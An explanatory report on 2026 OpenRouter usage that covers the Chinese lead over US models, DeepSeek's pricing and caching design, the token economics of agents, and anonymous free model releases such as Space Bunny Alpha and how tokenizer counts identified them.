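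The Chinese total reached 11.13 trillion tokens in the last week of May, still below its early April peak. It was 18.42 trillion by the second week of June. *连续七周增长！中国大模型周调用量达27.58万亿Token，是美国的四倍以上* (宋, 2026) reported 27.58 trillion for the week of 6 to 12 July, when Chinese models held all of the top six places.

Some of the apparent swings in the lead came from US models entering or leaving the chart, most obviously in late July, when the ratio reached 14.1. The combined share of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which individual models make the list. It fell from 72% of token requests on OpenRouter in June 2025 to 33% a year later, according to a report by the research firm Exponential View cited in *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%* (宋, 2026). Listed US models had just 9% of the platform's tokens in the last full week of June 2026, so the weekly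 count showed the direction of the change but greatly understated how much US models were still used.

US models briefly narrowed the gap in early September. The US total rose 31.6% in the week of 7 to 13 September, to 21.76 trillion tokens, mostly because of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Two weeks later it had fallen to 14.2 trillion. DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash on 10 September, at lower prices than its predecessor, and 每日经济新闻 reported it already in sixth place after three full days. The timing suggests that some developers moved from Luna to the new model, but the weekly totals don't track individual customers.

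The Chinese lead continued into a 23rd week, which was one of its weaker ones. Growth rates published by 宋 imply that the Chinese total fell to 57.5 trillion tokens in the week of 28 September to 4 October, while the US total rose to 16.2 trillion. Space Bunny Alpha, the anonymous model that the newspaper assigned to neither country, ranked first, so it must have had at least as many tokens as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had about 25.6 trillion.

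The following week, Space Bunny was gone from the chart and the Chinese total jumped 51%, to 86.74 trillion tokens, while the platform's total grew by only 3.6%. Much of Space Bunny's usage may have moved to listed Chinese models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained about 15 trillion tokens, and StepFun's Step 5 Preview entered the chart with 8.84 trillion. If Space Bunny was Chinese, at least part of the jump was usage moving from one Chinese model to another.

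In the 25th week, ending 18 October, the Chinese and US totals both fell 8% to 9%, according to 东方财富网, leaving the ratio at 4.6. By the 30th week, the Chinese total was 111.16 trillion tokens and the US total was 19.21 trillion.

Chinese models' weekly total peaked in the 31st week, which ended on 29 November. 央广网 reported that it fell 18.4% the following week, which implies a peak of about 166 trillion tokens, or roughly two thirds of OpenRouter's traffic. Listed US models had 18.27 trillion. In the 32nd week, the US total rose 16%, and Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 9.21 trillion of the US tokens, up 40% from the previous week.

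Listed Chinese models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 39% in the first week of June to 58% in the first week of December, while listed US models' share barely changed, from 8.9% to 9%. The combined share of anonymous models and models outside the chart fell from 52% to 33%. Usage became more concentrated in the most popular models, most of which were Chinese. Some of the listed Chinese models' gain may have come from less popular Chinese models outside the chart.

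### How often first place changed

The leading model changed much more often than the leading country. At least eight different models held first place in the 15 weeks between 6 July and 18 October:

| Week or weeks | Model in first place | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 6–12 July | Hy3 (free) | Tencent |
| 20–26 July | MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi |
| 27 July–2 August | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek |
| 3–9 August | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | DeepSeek |
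| 31 August–6 September | Hy4 preview | Tencent |
| 7–13 September | GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI |
| 14–27 September | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek |
| 28 September–4 October | Space Bunny Alpha | Undisclosed |
| 5–18 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek |

Models could lose traffic almost as quickly as they had gained it. MiMo-V2.5 had 10.5 trillion tokens in the week it led, according to 每经网, National Business Daily's website. A week later it had about 6.3 trillion, judging by 华侨网's August figures, and fell to second behind DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had 7.22 trillion according to Wallstreetcn's *Over 7 Trillion! DeepSeek V4 Flash Tops Global Weekly Usage* (2026). By the second week of September, MiMo-V2.5 had recovered to 7.77 trillion, after more than tripling in a week.

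The top-ranked name could also change because a developer had updated its own model. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, the finished version of a model DeepSeek had first released as a preview, grew by 570% in early August and took first place. The preview fell by 19% but still ranked third.

Some models lasted longer. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed on the chart for about six months before dropping off in June, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed for nearly four months. Each added to its country's total while it was on the chart, whatever its rank.

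Frequent changes in the top model made the Chinese lead more durable for much of the year. MiniMax, Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek all had a model in first place at some point, so when developers left one Chinese model, another could often replace it. The exception was April, when Alibaba's two models dropped off the chart and no other Chinese model grew enough to make up the difference.

### The growing dependence on DeepSeek

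From October the lead depended much more on one company, DeepSeek. Its models ranked first for nine consecutive weeks up to 6 December. V4.1 Flash led for the first two, and a newer version, V4.1 Flash 1017, led for the other seven. In the last of those weeks, the newer version processed 85.9 trillion tokens, more than the next nine models combined.

The table below separates DeepSeek's listed models from the other Chinese models. The August and November rows include only the DeepSeek models named in news reports, so DeepSeek's real share may have been higher in those weeks.

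| Week (2026) | DeepSeek (trillions) | Share of listed Chinese total | Other listed Chinese (trillions) | Listed US (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–21 June | 7.47 | 40% | 11.3 | 5.76 |
| 3–9 August | 14.7 | 43% | 19.5 | 9.17 |
| 31 August–6 September | 17.6 | 31% | 39.1 | 16.5 |
| 16–22 November | 80.4 | 72% | 30.8 | 19.21 |
| 30 November–6 December | 99.2 | 73% | 36.3 | 21.26 |

DeepSeek accounted for all the growth in the Chinese total between early September and early December. Its listed models gained about 82 trillion tokens, while the other listed Chinese models lost about 3 trillion, even though OpenRouter's total traffic doubled. The list included five other Chinese models in both weeks, so the difference isn't just due to how many made the list.

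Without DeepSeek's tokens, Chinese models would still have led in all five weeks, but their lead over US models in early December would have been 1.7 to one instead of 6.4 to one. This comparison isn't a forecast of what would happen if developers stopped using DeepSeek, because they would send the work to other models, and whether the lead survived would depend on which ones they chose. The US total would be well over 100 trillion tokens if they all chose US models, but the country totals would barely change if they chose Z.ai or Tencent.

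## Why agents use so many tokens and favour low prices

DeepSeek has dominated the chart since October with V4.1 Flash, a model it designed for agents. An agent is a program in which a model works through a task in many steps, calling tools and rereading its earlier work. The model has already read most of the text that an agent sends it. Whoever pays for the agent therefore cares a great deal about the price of tokens, especially those the model is rereading.

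### How one task becomes millions of tokens

The coding tool in the earlier example needed only two requests to fix a bug. A longer job, such as finding out why an online shop's checkout page fails, can take an agent dozens of requests. The first request describes the available tools, such as those for searching files or running tests. The model replies with a tool call, and the agent's software carries it out and returns the result. The model then chooses its next step, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that the page works.

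The model retains nothing between requests, so each request repeats the instructions, files and earlier results. A request that adds a 50-token test result may also include 50,000 tokens of history.

The total therefore grows much faster than the number of steps. Take an agent whose first request contains 5,000 tokens and whose conversation gets 1,000 tokens longer at each step, counting both the model's reply and the tool's result:

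| Steps | Tokens in the last request | Total input tokens | Share repeated from earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14,000 | 95,000 | 85% |
| 20 | 24,000 | 290,000 | 92% |
| 40 | 44,000 | 980,000 | 96% |
| 80 | 84,000 | 3,560,000 | 98% |

In general, a task that starts with *s* tokens and adds *d* at each step uses *ns* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens over *n* steps. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and in a long task it is much larger than the first. Doubling the steps from 40 to 80 makes the conversation 1.9 times as long but multiplies the total input by 3.6.

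Agents can slow this growth by replacing their older steps with a summary, and many do so when a conversation approaches the model's input limit. V4.1 Flash accepts up to a million tokens, so an agent can run for a long time before it has to shorten its history.

The same arithmetic complicates the comparison between countries. If one model needs 40 steps for a job that another finishes in 20, OpenRouter will log 3.4 times as many tokens for the first model. A less efficient model can therefore rise in the chart without doing more work. The weekly totals don't show whether Chinese models take more steps than US models, so a four-to-one ratio in tokens doesn't necessarily mean four times as much work.

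### How much agents use

Agents accounted for 79% of the tokens on OpenRouter in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025, according to OpenRouter's annual report. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) puts the share at 8% in October 2025.

The report compares API keys, the codes that identify customers' programs to OpenRouter, according to whether they behave like agents or like people. These are its figures for October 2026:

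| Measure | Agentic keys | Human keys |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per request | 86,200 | about 3,500 |
| Average turns per conversation | 112 | 6 |
| Requests that use a tool | 80% | 1% |
| Median time between requests | 8.5 seconds | 47 seconds |

Almost all of the difference in length between agent and human requests comes from input. Input made up 99% of agentic tokens, which leaves about 860 tokens of output in an average request. For human keys, OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026), a newsletter from October, put output and reasoning at around 12% of tokens, or about 420 per request. Agent requests therefore had roughly twice as much output as human requests, but nearly 28 times as much input.

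Agents first used more tokens than people on 6 February, three days before the start of the first week in which listed Chinese models led US models. The timing suggests a link, but the growth of agents can't be the whole explanation, because agents kept extending their lead over people through the spring while Chinese models lost theirs for two weeks in April. OpenRouter adds that only a few developers had models good enough for agents' work in January and February, and that open-weight models became good enough as the year went on. Agents gave customers a reason to look for cheap tokens, but customers also needed a cheap model that could complete the work.

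### How OpenRouter identifies an agent

OpenRouter infers which keys belong to agents from each key's behaviour. Each month, it scores every key from 0 to 1 using seven weighted signals, including how often the key's requests call a tool, how many tools each request offers, how many turns each request contains and how much time passes between requests. It classifies keys that score 0.5 or more as agentic, those below 0.25 as human and those in between as mixed.

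The label applies to the whole key, so if a company uses one key for both a customer chatbot and a coding agent, all of that key's tokens go into the same category. OpenRouter also cautions that a person may be closely supervising an agentic key. "Human" in these figures is probably closer to "not an agent", since a program that sorts a shop's emails one at a time, without tools, could easily be labelled human although nobody reads its requests.

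Some of the contrast between the two groups comes from how OpenRouter defines them. It uses tool calls and turns to decide which keys are agentic, so agentic keys will necessarily have more tool calls and longer conversations. But borderline cases are unlikely to explain a rise from 19% to 79% if OpenRouter scored both months in the same way.

### Paying less to reread

When a model reads a text, it calculates a set of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. If the next request starts with exactly the same text, those numbers will be the same, so the provider can store them and reuse them instead of recalculating them. This technique, called prompt caching, makes cache reads cheap.

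The match has to start at the first token and continue without a break, because each token's numbers depend on the tokens before it. Putting the current time at the top of every request would make an agent's whole history cost full price at every step. Most agents add new material at the end, so caching works well for them.

Providers handle cache storage differently. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, or twice the normal price for an hour. The five-minute option pays for itself after a single cache read. DeepSeek's price list has no separate charge for storage, and according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company keeps the main part of the cache for at least 72 hours. A developer using DeepSeek can therefore resume an agent's task the next morning and still get the cached price.

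Cache reads rose from about 60% of agentic tokens on OpenRouter in January to just under 90% in September. Over the same period, the share of agentic input that the median provider served from its cache rose from 44% to 85%. DeepSeek had the highest rate, at about 96%.

Caching helps to explain why agents went from paying more per token than humans to paying less. In the week of 5 January, usage cost an average of $1.00 per million tokens on agentic keys and $0.82 on human keys. By the week of 9 November, the averages were $0.12 on agentic keys and $0.41 on human keys. Agents also moved to cheaper models over those months, and the averages don't separate the two effects.

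### What one request costs

每日经济新闻 reported DeepSeek's prices for V4.1 Flash when they took effect on 10 September. The off-peak dollar equivalents below come from Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), and the peak ones come from LLM Gateway's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. All prices are per million tokens.

| Type of token | V4.1 Flash, off-peak | V4.1 Flash, peak | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
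| Cached input | 0.02 yuan ($0.003) | 0.04 yuan ($0.006) | $0.20 |
| New input | 1 yuan ($0.15) | 2 yuan ($0.30) | $4 |
| Output | 4 yuan ($0.60) | 8 yuan ($1.20) | $20 |

A cached token costs a twentieth as much as a new one on Opus 5.5 and a fiftieth as much on V4.1 Flash. Until recently, cached tokens on leading US models usually cost a tenth as much as new ones.

Yicai Global reported that about 90% of V4.1 Flash's volume came from cache reads. Applying that share to OpenRouter's average agentic request, with 1% for output, gives these costs in US cents:

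| Part of the request | Tokens | V4.1 Flash, off-peak | V4.1 Flash, peak | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 77,580 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| New input | 7,758 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 3.1 |
| Output | 862 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.7 |
| Total | 86,200 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 6.4 |

On Opus 5.5, the request costs 33 times V4.1 Flash's off-peak price and 17 times its peak price. A hundred such requests would cost 19 cents on V4.1 Flash off-peak and $6.38 on Opus 5.5. At Anthropic's $5 storage rate for all new input, each Opus request would cost 7.2 cents.

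Without caching, the same request would cost 1.3 cents on V4.1 Flash off-peak and 36 cents on Opus 5.5. The price gap would still be large, but an agent on either model would cost several times more to run.

Cached prices matter more as a task gets longer, because new text grows in proportion to the number of steps, while rereading grows roughly with the square of that number. In the 80-step example, the 84,000 tokens of new input would cost 34 cents on Opus 5.5, and rereading would cost 70 cents if every repeated token came from the cache. At the full input price, rereading would cost $13.90.

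Anthropic's price cuts show how much the price of cache reads matters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5, although its input and output prices fell by only 20%. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reported that Anthropic attributed the larger saving to the model using fewer tokens. But Anthropic also cut the price of cache reads from $0.50 to $0.20. The 86,200-token request would have cost 9.9 cents at Opus 5's prices, and the new prices make it 36% cheaper even if it uses just as many tokens.

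Comparisons of headline prices can overlook the fact that output makes up only 1% of the tokens an agent uses. The consultancy Sinolytics, for example, compared an earlier DeepSeek model's output price of $0.28 with Claude Opus 4.8's $25, which is 89 times as high.

The 33-fold gap is calculated with both models using the same number of tokens, but a stronger model may finish a job in fewer steps. If Opus 5.5 needed half as many steps, the job would cost between a quarter and a half as much. Opus would still cost at least eight times as much as V4.1 Flash off-peak.

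At these prices, customers can process a very large number of tokens for very little money. V4.1 Flash processed 19.6 trillion tokens in the 22nd week of the Chinese lead. If 90% of those were cache reads, the cache reads alone exceeded the combined total of the listed US models. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, they would have cost all of the model's customers together about $53,000.

But price isn't the only thing customers look at. Yicai Global reported that V4.1 Flash's cache reads cost about 80% less than those of similar models such as Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash, but GLM 5.3 Flash still ranked second that week.

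### Using a small part of a large model

The leading Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts. Much of each model consists of small networks, or experts, only a few of which process each token. In each layer of V4.1 Flash, one expert handles every token, and the model picks six more for each token from a pool of 384.

The saving is easiest to see by comparing a model's total parameters with the number active for each token:

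| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 8 billion for input, 16 billion for output | 1.4% and 2.9% |
| Step 5 Preview | 600 billion | 27 billion | 4.5% |
| Hy4 preview | 770 billion | 49 billion | 6.4% |

V4.1 Flash is almost twice as large as its predecessor, not counting another 196 billion parameters in a lookup table, but it uses fewer parameters to read a token. This design reduces calculation but doesn't save memory, because the provider has to keep all the experts loaded in case they are needed for a token. It therefore works best for a provider with enough customers to keep most of the experts in use.

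US developers also use mixture of experts. Mainstream Chinese models activate up to about 10% of their parameters, while US models activate 15% to 30%, according to the Financial Times' Chinese edition, as cited by 华侨网. The Chinese figure is consistent with those for the models above. The US range is harder to trust because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their leading models.

V4.1 Flash uses fewer parameters for input than for output because DeepSeek divided its 40 layers in half. In an ordinary model, every input token passes through every layer, since each layer calculates its keys and values from the output of the layer below. In V4.1 Flash, the upper 20 layers take the keys and values for the wider conversation directly from the output of the 20th layer. Most input tokens can stop there, and only the last 128 go through the upper half before the model starts to write.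 According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, this nearly halves the work of reading new input. The saving would be much smaller for a program that sent short questions and received long answers.

### Shrinking the cache

A provider that loads a cached token avoids most of the calculation but still has to store and move the token's keys and values. With long conversations and many customers, storage becomes a major expense.

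Dividing the layers into two halves doesn't reduce that storage, so DeepSeek's saving comes from other changes. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) finds that the general design's cache is exactly as large as an ordinary model's, because each upper layer still stores its own keys and values.

V4.1 Flash saves memory mainly by sharing stored entries between layers. Only four of its 40 layers store entries for the whole conversation. Another 34 reuse those entries, and the first two use only nearby text. DeepSeek also stores most of the numbers in four bits each, about half the space its previous models used.

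The report's figure of 890 bytes per token follows from these choices. The published dimensions imply that each entry takes 356 bytes, including the data that helps the model find it. Three of the four layers store one entry for every two tokens, so each uses 178 bytes per token. The fourth stores one entry for every token and uses 356 bytes, which brings the total to 890.

At that size, the cache for an 86,200-token conversation takes up about 77 megabytes. V4 Flash would need about four times as much. DeepSeek's first model, which used 437 times as much per token, would need roughly 34 gigabytes.

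V4.1 Flash also reads only a small part of the cache for each new token. An ordinary model compares each new token with every earlier one, so writing gets slower and more expensive as the conversation grows. V4.1 Flash scores the stored entries and uses the 512 most relevant in each layer, along with the last 128 tokens. DeepSeek calculated that lengthening a conversation from 4,000 tokens to a million increases the computation needed for the next token by only a quarter.

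For longer storage, DeepSeek moves the cache to solid-state drives, where V4.1 Flash needs about an eighth of the space that V4 Flash did. Almost half of the old cache held data about nearby text, which agents rarely needed again after a few minutes. DeepSeek now discards that data and, when necessary, rebuilds an approximation of it from the last 128 tokens. According to the report, the approximation barely affects answer quality.

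### Idle hours and competing providers

Computers that run AI models cost nearly as much when idle as when busy, so providers have good reason to charge less when demand is low. DeepSeek charges half price outside its peak hours. LLM Gateway lists those peak hours as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC from Monday to Friday (9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. in Beijing), so the discount covers 79% of the week.

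The off-peak period also covers the entire nine-to-five working day in both New York and San Francisco, so US developers can use DeepSeek at half the peak rate without changing their schedules. Developers in China pay the peak rate for most of their office hours, and Europeans pay it for part of the morning.

Open weights add competition because any inference provider on OpenRouter can undercut the model's developer. The number of these providers grew from 78 to 131 in a year.

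The provider Doubleword charges $0.09 per million tokens for new input, $0.02 for cached input and $0.18 for output on DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, though its capacity for immediate answers at these prices is limited. DeepSeek's own prices at the model's release were $0.14, $0.0028 and $0.28, according to the newsletter article *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. Compared with those release prices, Doubleword is about a third cheaper for new input and output but charges about seven times as much for cached input.

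Doubleword would be cheaper for a single long document, but it would charge 0.24 cents for the average agentic request, compared with 0.15 cents at DeepSeek's launch price. An agent's owner who compared only input and output prices would choose the more expensive provider.

### Subsidy or efficiency

A model's low price may reflect low running costs, or the developer may be selling at a loss to win customers. A survey by the Swiss bank UBS found that Chinese developers weren't selling at a loss. Yicai Global reported that their gross margins were mostly between 20% and 40%, which UBS attributed to better model design and more efficient training and operation.

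A gross margin counts only the direct cost of serving customers. At 30%, a developer that takes in $100 spends $70 on serving them and has $30 left for everything else, including research and training new models. It may still lose money overall and rely on investors or a profitable parent company to cover the difference. Tencent and Xiaomi, for instance, have large businesses outside AI. The range also describes whole companies, so a company within it could still lose money on its cheapest model.

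Doubleword's prices support UBS on new input and output. As an outside provider, Doubleword has little reason to subsidise DeepSeek's model, yet it charged less than DeepSeek for both. It charged much more for cached input, so its prices don't show whether DeepSeek covers its costs there. DeepSeek may just have better storage, since much of its technical report is about the cache.

Cheap electricity and data centres in China are another possible advantage, which the Financial Times' Chinese edition also mentions. They would lower DeepSeek's costs on its own service, but not those of a US provider running a DeepSeek model in Virginia.

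Other evidence suggests that some prices were promotional. The blog post *How DeepSeek V4 Price Cuts Rewrite the Cost Model for AI Agents* (2026) reports that DeepSeek cut its cached prices to a tenth of their launch level in the spring of 2026 and offered a 75% discount on V4 Pro until the end of May. Several developers also offered models for free, which efficiency gains cannot explain.

DeepSeek then raised its prices in August, according to another blog post, *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price*. The September price cut mostly reversed that increase. On V4 Flash, the average agentic request would have cost 0.15 cents at the end of July and nearly 0.3 cents off-peak after the increase. On V4.1 Flash, it cost 0.19 cents off-peak in September and twice that at peak. DeepSeek's launch announcement (2026) said the company was passing on the savings from the new design, which is true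 only compared with August.

V4.1 Flash needs an eighth of the storage that V4 Flash did, but its off-peak cached price of 0.02 yuan is the same as V4 Flash's was in the spring. Either DeepSeek now earns much more on each cache read than it did then, or it was selling cache reads below cost in the spring.

A subsidy could not plausibly explain the whole price gap between DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Even if DeepSeek charged only half of what V4.1 Flash costs to run, a break-even off-peak price would still be about a seventeenth of Anthropic's. Efficiency and whatever margin Anthropic earns probably account for much of the difference. A modest subsidy could matter much more between Chinese models, whose prices are closer together.

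Customers have responded strongly to price. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) gives a price elasticity of 5.5 for the second quarter of 2026, meaning a 1% fall in price went with a rise of about 5.5% in tokens. By the fourth quarter, the elasticity had fallen to 1.2. The measure can't separate the effect of price from growth that would have happened anyway, and agents were spreading quickly in both periods.

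DeepSeek's price changes provide a rough test of how much price affects usage. Its listed models had 21% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 3 to 9 August and 15% in the first week of September, after the price increase. By the week of 5 to 11 October, a month after the price cut, V4.1 Flash alone had 24%. Other things changed too, since Tencent released Hy4 preview in late August and V4.1 Flash was better than the model it replaced.

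## Free releases and anonymous models

Some of the most popular models on OpenRouter have been free, usually for a few weeks after their release. Tencent's Hy3, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus and the code-named Space Bunny Alpha each took first place while they were free.

The developer pays for the computing during a giveaway and mainly gets exposure in return. Programmers can try a free model without asking anyone for a budget, and some will keep using it once it costs money. The developer also learns from heavy traffic where the model fails. Because OpenRouter's weekly chart counts free and paid tokens equally, a giveaway can lift an unknown model to the top of the chart, which newspapers report every week.

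This publicity is cheaper than the token counts suggest. Space Bunny processed 52.6 trillion tokens in its two weeks on the chart. EconoTimes' *MiniMax Releases M3.1 Flash After Space Bunny Leads OpenCode Usage* (2026) lists the finished model at $0.15 per million tokens of new input, $0.015 for cached input and $0.60 for output. If 90% of the tokens were cache reads and 1% were output, the traffic would have been worth about $1.7 million at those prices.

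Some developers also release models anonymously. *Space Bunny* (Blanco, 2026), an article on the blog of the web host Donweb, describes this as a way to measure real reactions before the developer risks its reputation. If the model disappoints, the developer can withdraw it quietly.

### What happens to users' text

OpenRouter runs anonymous releases through its Stealth Program. Developers offer these models free for a limited period and may collect users' text in exchange, according to the *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), last updated on 14 September.

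OpenRouter gets a permanent right to store the text and use it to run and improve its own service. The anonymous developer may train on the text only if the model's listing discloses this. OpenRouter replaces each user's identity with a code and promises to contractually forbid developers from identifying users. But any personal data inside a prompt still goes to the developer. OpenRouter may withhold the developer's name and origin, so a user might not know which country's company is receiving the text.

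OpenRouter's general terms of service first mentioned this licence on 7 July 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to such documents. Before that, users of an anonymous model had to rely on its listing. The notice for Hunter Alpha, an anonymous model from March, allowed its provider to log everything and use it to improve the model, as quoted in a news report carried by LexisNexis.

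The terms still vary from model to model:

| Free model | Could the provider keep users' text? | Could it use the text to improve its models or products? |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter Alpha | Yes | Yes |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (free) | Yes | Yes |
| Ox Alpha | Yes | No |
| Space Bunny Alpha, through OpenRouter | Yes | No |
| Space Bunny, through OpenCode | No | No |
| Crouton Alpha | Yes | No |

Ox Alpha was an early release of Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash, according to OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* page. OpenRouter listed Crouton Alpha on 3 November without naming its developer. The coding tool OpenCode offered Space Bunny separately, on stricter privacy terms.

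Nemotron is the only US model in the table. Nvidia kept more rights over users' text than MiniMax did with Space Bunny. A notice for the free version on OpenRouter's *NVIDIA* page asks users not to upload confidential or personal data, because Nvidia logs their use for security and to improve its products.

Training data therefore can't explain every free release. The developers of Space Bunny, Ox Alpha and Crouton Alpha ruled out training on customers' requests, which leaves reach, testing and publicity as possible motives. Customers can also opt out of training through separate OpenRouter account settings for free and paid models. OpenRouter then won't send their requests to providers that train on them.

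### How many tokens stayed with Hy3

Tencent released Hy3 on 6 July. In *tencent/Hy3*, published that day, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the model has 295 billion parameters and would be free on OpenRouter until 21 July. The free version ranked first for two weeks. In the week of 20 to 26 July, after Tencent withdrew the free version, its usage fell 85% to 1.76 trillion tokens, while usage of the paid version rose to 3.94 trillion.

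An 85% fall implies that the free version had processed about 11.7 trillion tokens the week before. Dividing 3.94 trillion by 11.7 trillion suggests that the paid version kept 34% of the traffic, but that figure is slightly too low because the free version was still available at the start of the week.

At the previous week's pace of 1.68 trillion tokens a day, the free version would have taken about 25 hours to process 1.76 trillion. This is consistent with a withdrawal early on 21 July, which would have left only the paid version available for about six days. The paid version's 3.94 trillion tokens would then average roughly 0.66 trillion a day, or 39% of the free version's pace.

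The paid version already had some use the week before, but less than 0.36 trillion tokens, since 宋 reported that it grew by more than 999%. Subtracting that earlier use gives a best estimate of about 36%. The figure could be as high as 47% if the free version stayed available through all of 21 July with falling traffic, because the paid version would then have had only five full days.

This share measures tokens, not customers, so a few companies that use agents heavily could account for most of the usage that stayed, even if thousands of casual users left.

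Some of the other traffic probably moved to rival Chinese models. MiMo-V2.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and StepFun's Step 3.7 Flash together gained about 3.3 trillion tokens that week. OpenRouter's total fell by about 4.2 trillion, so some people may have stopped running jobs they wouldn't pay for.

Hy3's remaining traffic held fairly steady. The model still processed 3.99 trillion tokens in the first week of September, even though Tencent had by then released its successor, Hy4 preview. But OpenRouter's total traffic had roughly doubled since July, so Hy3's share had halved.

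Tencent had tried the same approach in the spring. It released Hy3 preview on 22 April, and the free version was due to leave OpenRouter on 8 May, according to OpenRouter's *Tencent* page (2026). *The mysterious Hy3 LLM is topping OpenRouter Model Rankings*, a blog post, found that use of the paid version had been steady since that date. The paid version was inexpensive at $0.066 per million input tokens, about a third less than DeepSeek V4 Flash on OpenRouter at the time.

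The switch to a paid version may also make the model's growth in May look faster than it was. Hy3 preview's usage rose 210% in the week of 11 to 17 May, when it took first place. If that figure covers only the paid version, which was on sale for just three days of the previous week, even steady daily use would have produced a 133% rise.

### Space Bunny Alpha

Space Bunny Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on Wednesday 23 September, at 14:48 UTC. It accepted text, images and video, with a limit of a million input tokens. *MiniMax认领Space Bunny，M3.1 Flash即将正式发布* (陈, 2026) reports that it reached first place in the daily rankings of both OpenRouter and OpenCode within three days.

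It processed its first 13.9 trillion tokens in less than four and a half days, or about 3.2 trillion a day. 每日经济新闻 reported 38.7 trillion for the following week, 28 September to 4 October, or 5.5 trillion a day. That was 23% of all tokens on OpenRouter and about 50% more than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which ranked second.

A week later, Space Bunny had dropped off the chart. It must have had fewer tokens than the eighth-placed model's 5.02 trillion, a figure it would have passed within a day at its earlier pace. The free version had therefore either closed by about 5 October or lost nearly all its users.

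Free use is weaker evidence of demand than paid use, because users have no reason to economise. Blanco points out that users couldn't switch off Space Bunny's reasoning and that OpenRouter set it to the highest level by default. A paying customer might have chosen a lower level to save money.

Most of Space Bunny's traffic did not go through OpenRouter. MiniMax later said the model processed more than 200 trillion tokens while it was anonymous, about four times what OpenRouter's weekly charts recorded. OpenCode alone accounted for 6.8 trillion on 24 September, the model's first full day.

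### Identifying a model from its token counts

Developers almost immediately began guessing who had made Space Bunny. Some took "Space" as a reference to SpaceX, and others connected "Bunny" with China's Mid-Autumn Festival, which fell that week. Asking the model was no more reliable, since models can give false answers about their origin.

The model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, offered better evidence, because token counts for the same text differ between model families. A tester can send the same text to an anonymous model and several known ones, then compare the input token counts without relying on the models' answers.

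A single matching count is weak evidence, because many tokenizers split a short sentence into the same number of pieces. Testers therefore use many strings, preferably awkward ones such as rare words, code or mixed languages. In a test by YFarmX, Space Bunny's counts matched those of MiniMax's models on all 50 strings. A second test, by stealthprint, found 24 matches out of 24 with MiniMax M3 and M2.5.

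Suppose two unrelated tokenizers gave the same count for 80% of strings. If the results were independent, the chance of 50 matches in a row would be 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000. The chance would be much smaller if the strings were chosen to tell the tokenizers apart.

Even a perfect match identifies only the tokenizer. Developers who adapt an open-weight model usually keep its tokenizer, so another developer's variant of a MiniMax model could have passed the same test. The test also could not show which MiniMax model Space Bunny was. Blanco considered the counts strong evidence that it belonged to the MiniMax family, but saw its longer input limit as only a reasonable hint that it was a new generation.

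MiniMax opened a public test of a model called M3.1-Flash-Preview on 28 September, while Space Bunny was still anonymous. 财经网's *MiniMax 最新模型 M3.1-Flash-Preview 上线* (2026) reported that developers quickly connected the two. MiniMax confirmed the connection on 19 October, when it released M3.1 Flash and identified Space Bunny as an early version of it. OpenRouter now identifies Space Bunny the same way in its listing.

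The announcement let MiniMax introduce a new product that people had already used for 200 trillion tokens. MiniMax continued the free offer in another form by giving subscribers to its own coding tool unlimited use of M3.1 Flash until 25 October, according to 爱范儿's *全网霸屏的神秘太空兔揭晓，来自MiniMax新模型* (2026).

The confirmation also establishes that Chinese models led in the 22nd week. With Space Bunny included, the Chinese models in the top 20 had 85.8 trillion of OpenRouter's 146 trillion tokens, more than half.

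### Hunter Alpha, Owl Alpha and US precedents

Hunter Alpha had a similar but smaller start. It appeared on Wednesday 11 March and had processed 0.666 trillion tokens by Sunday, which put it in seventh place. Its listing described it as a model with more than a trillion parameters, built for agents and suited to OpenClaw. Space Bunny processed 21 times as many tokens in its first five days, but its share of OpenRouter's usage was only about three times as large because the platform had grown about sevenfold in between.

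Early speculation about who made Hunter Alpha centred on DeepSeek. Later that month, Xiaomi reportedly identified it as an early version of MiMo-V2-Pro, which took first place the week after Hunter Alpha joined the chart. Other developers have come forward sooner. Zhipu, for example, took five days in February to confirm that a model called Pony Alpha was part of its GLM-5 system.

Much less is known about Owl Alpha, which followed in May. AgentWiki's *OpenRouter Owl Alpha* describes it as a model for agents that accepts up to a million tokens of input, and attributes it to OpenRouter. That attribution is doubtful, since OpenRouter says in its current licence that it develops none of the anonymous models. The developer could be Chinese, American or from elsewhere.

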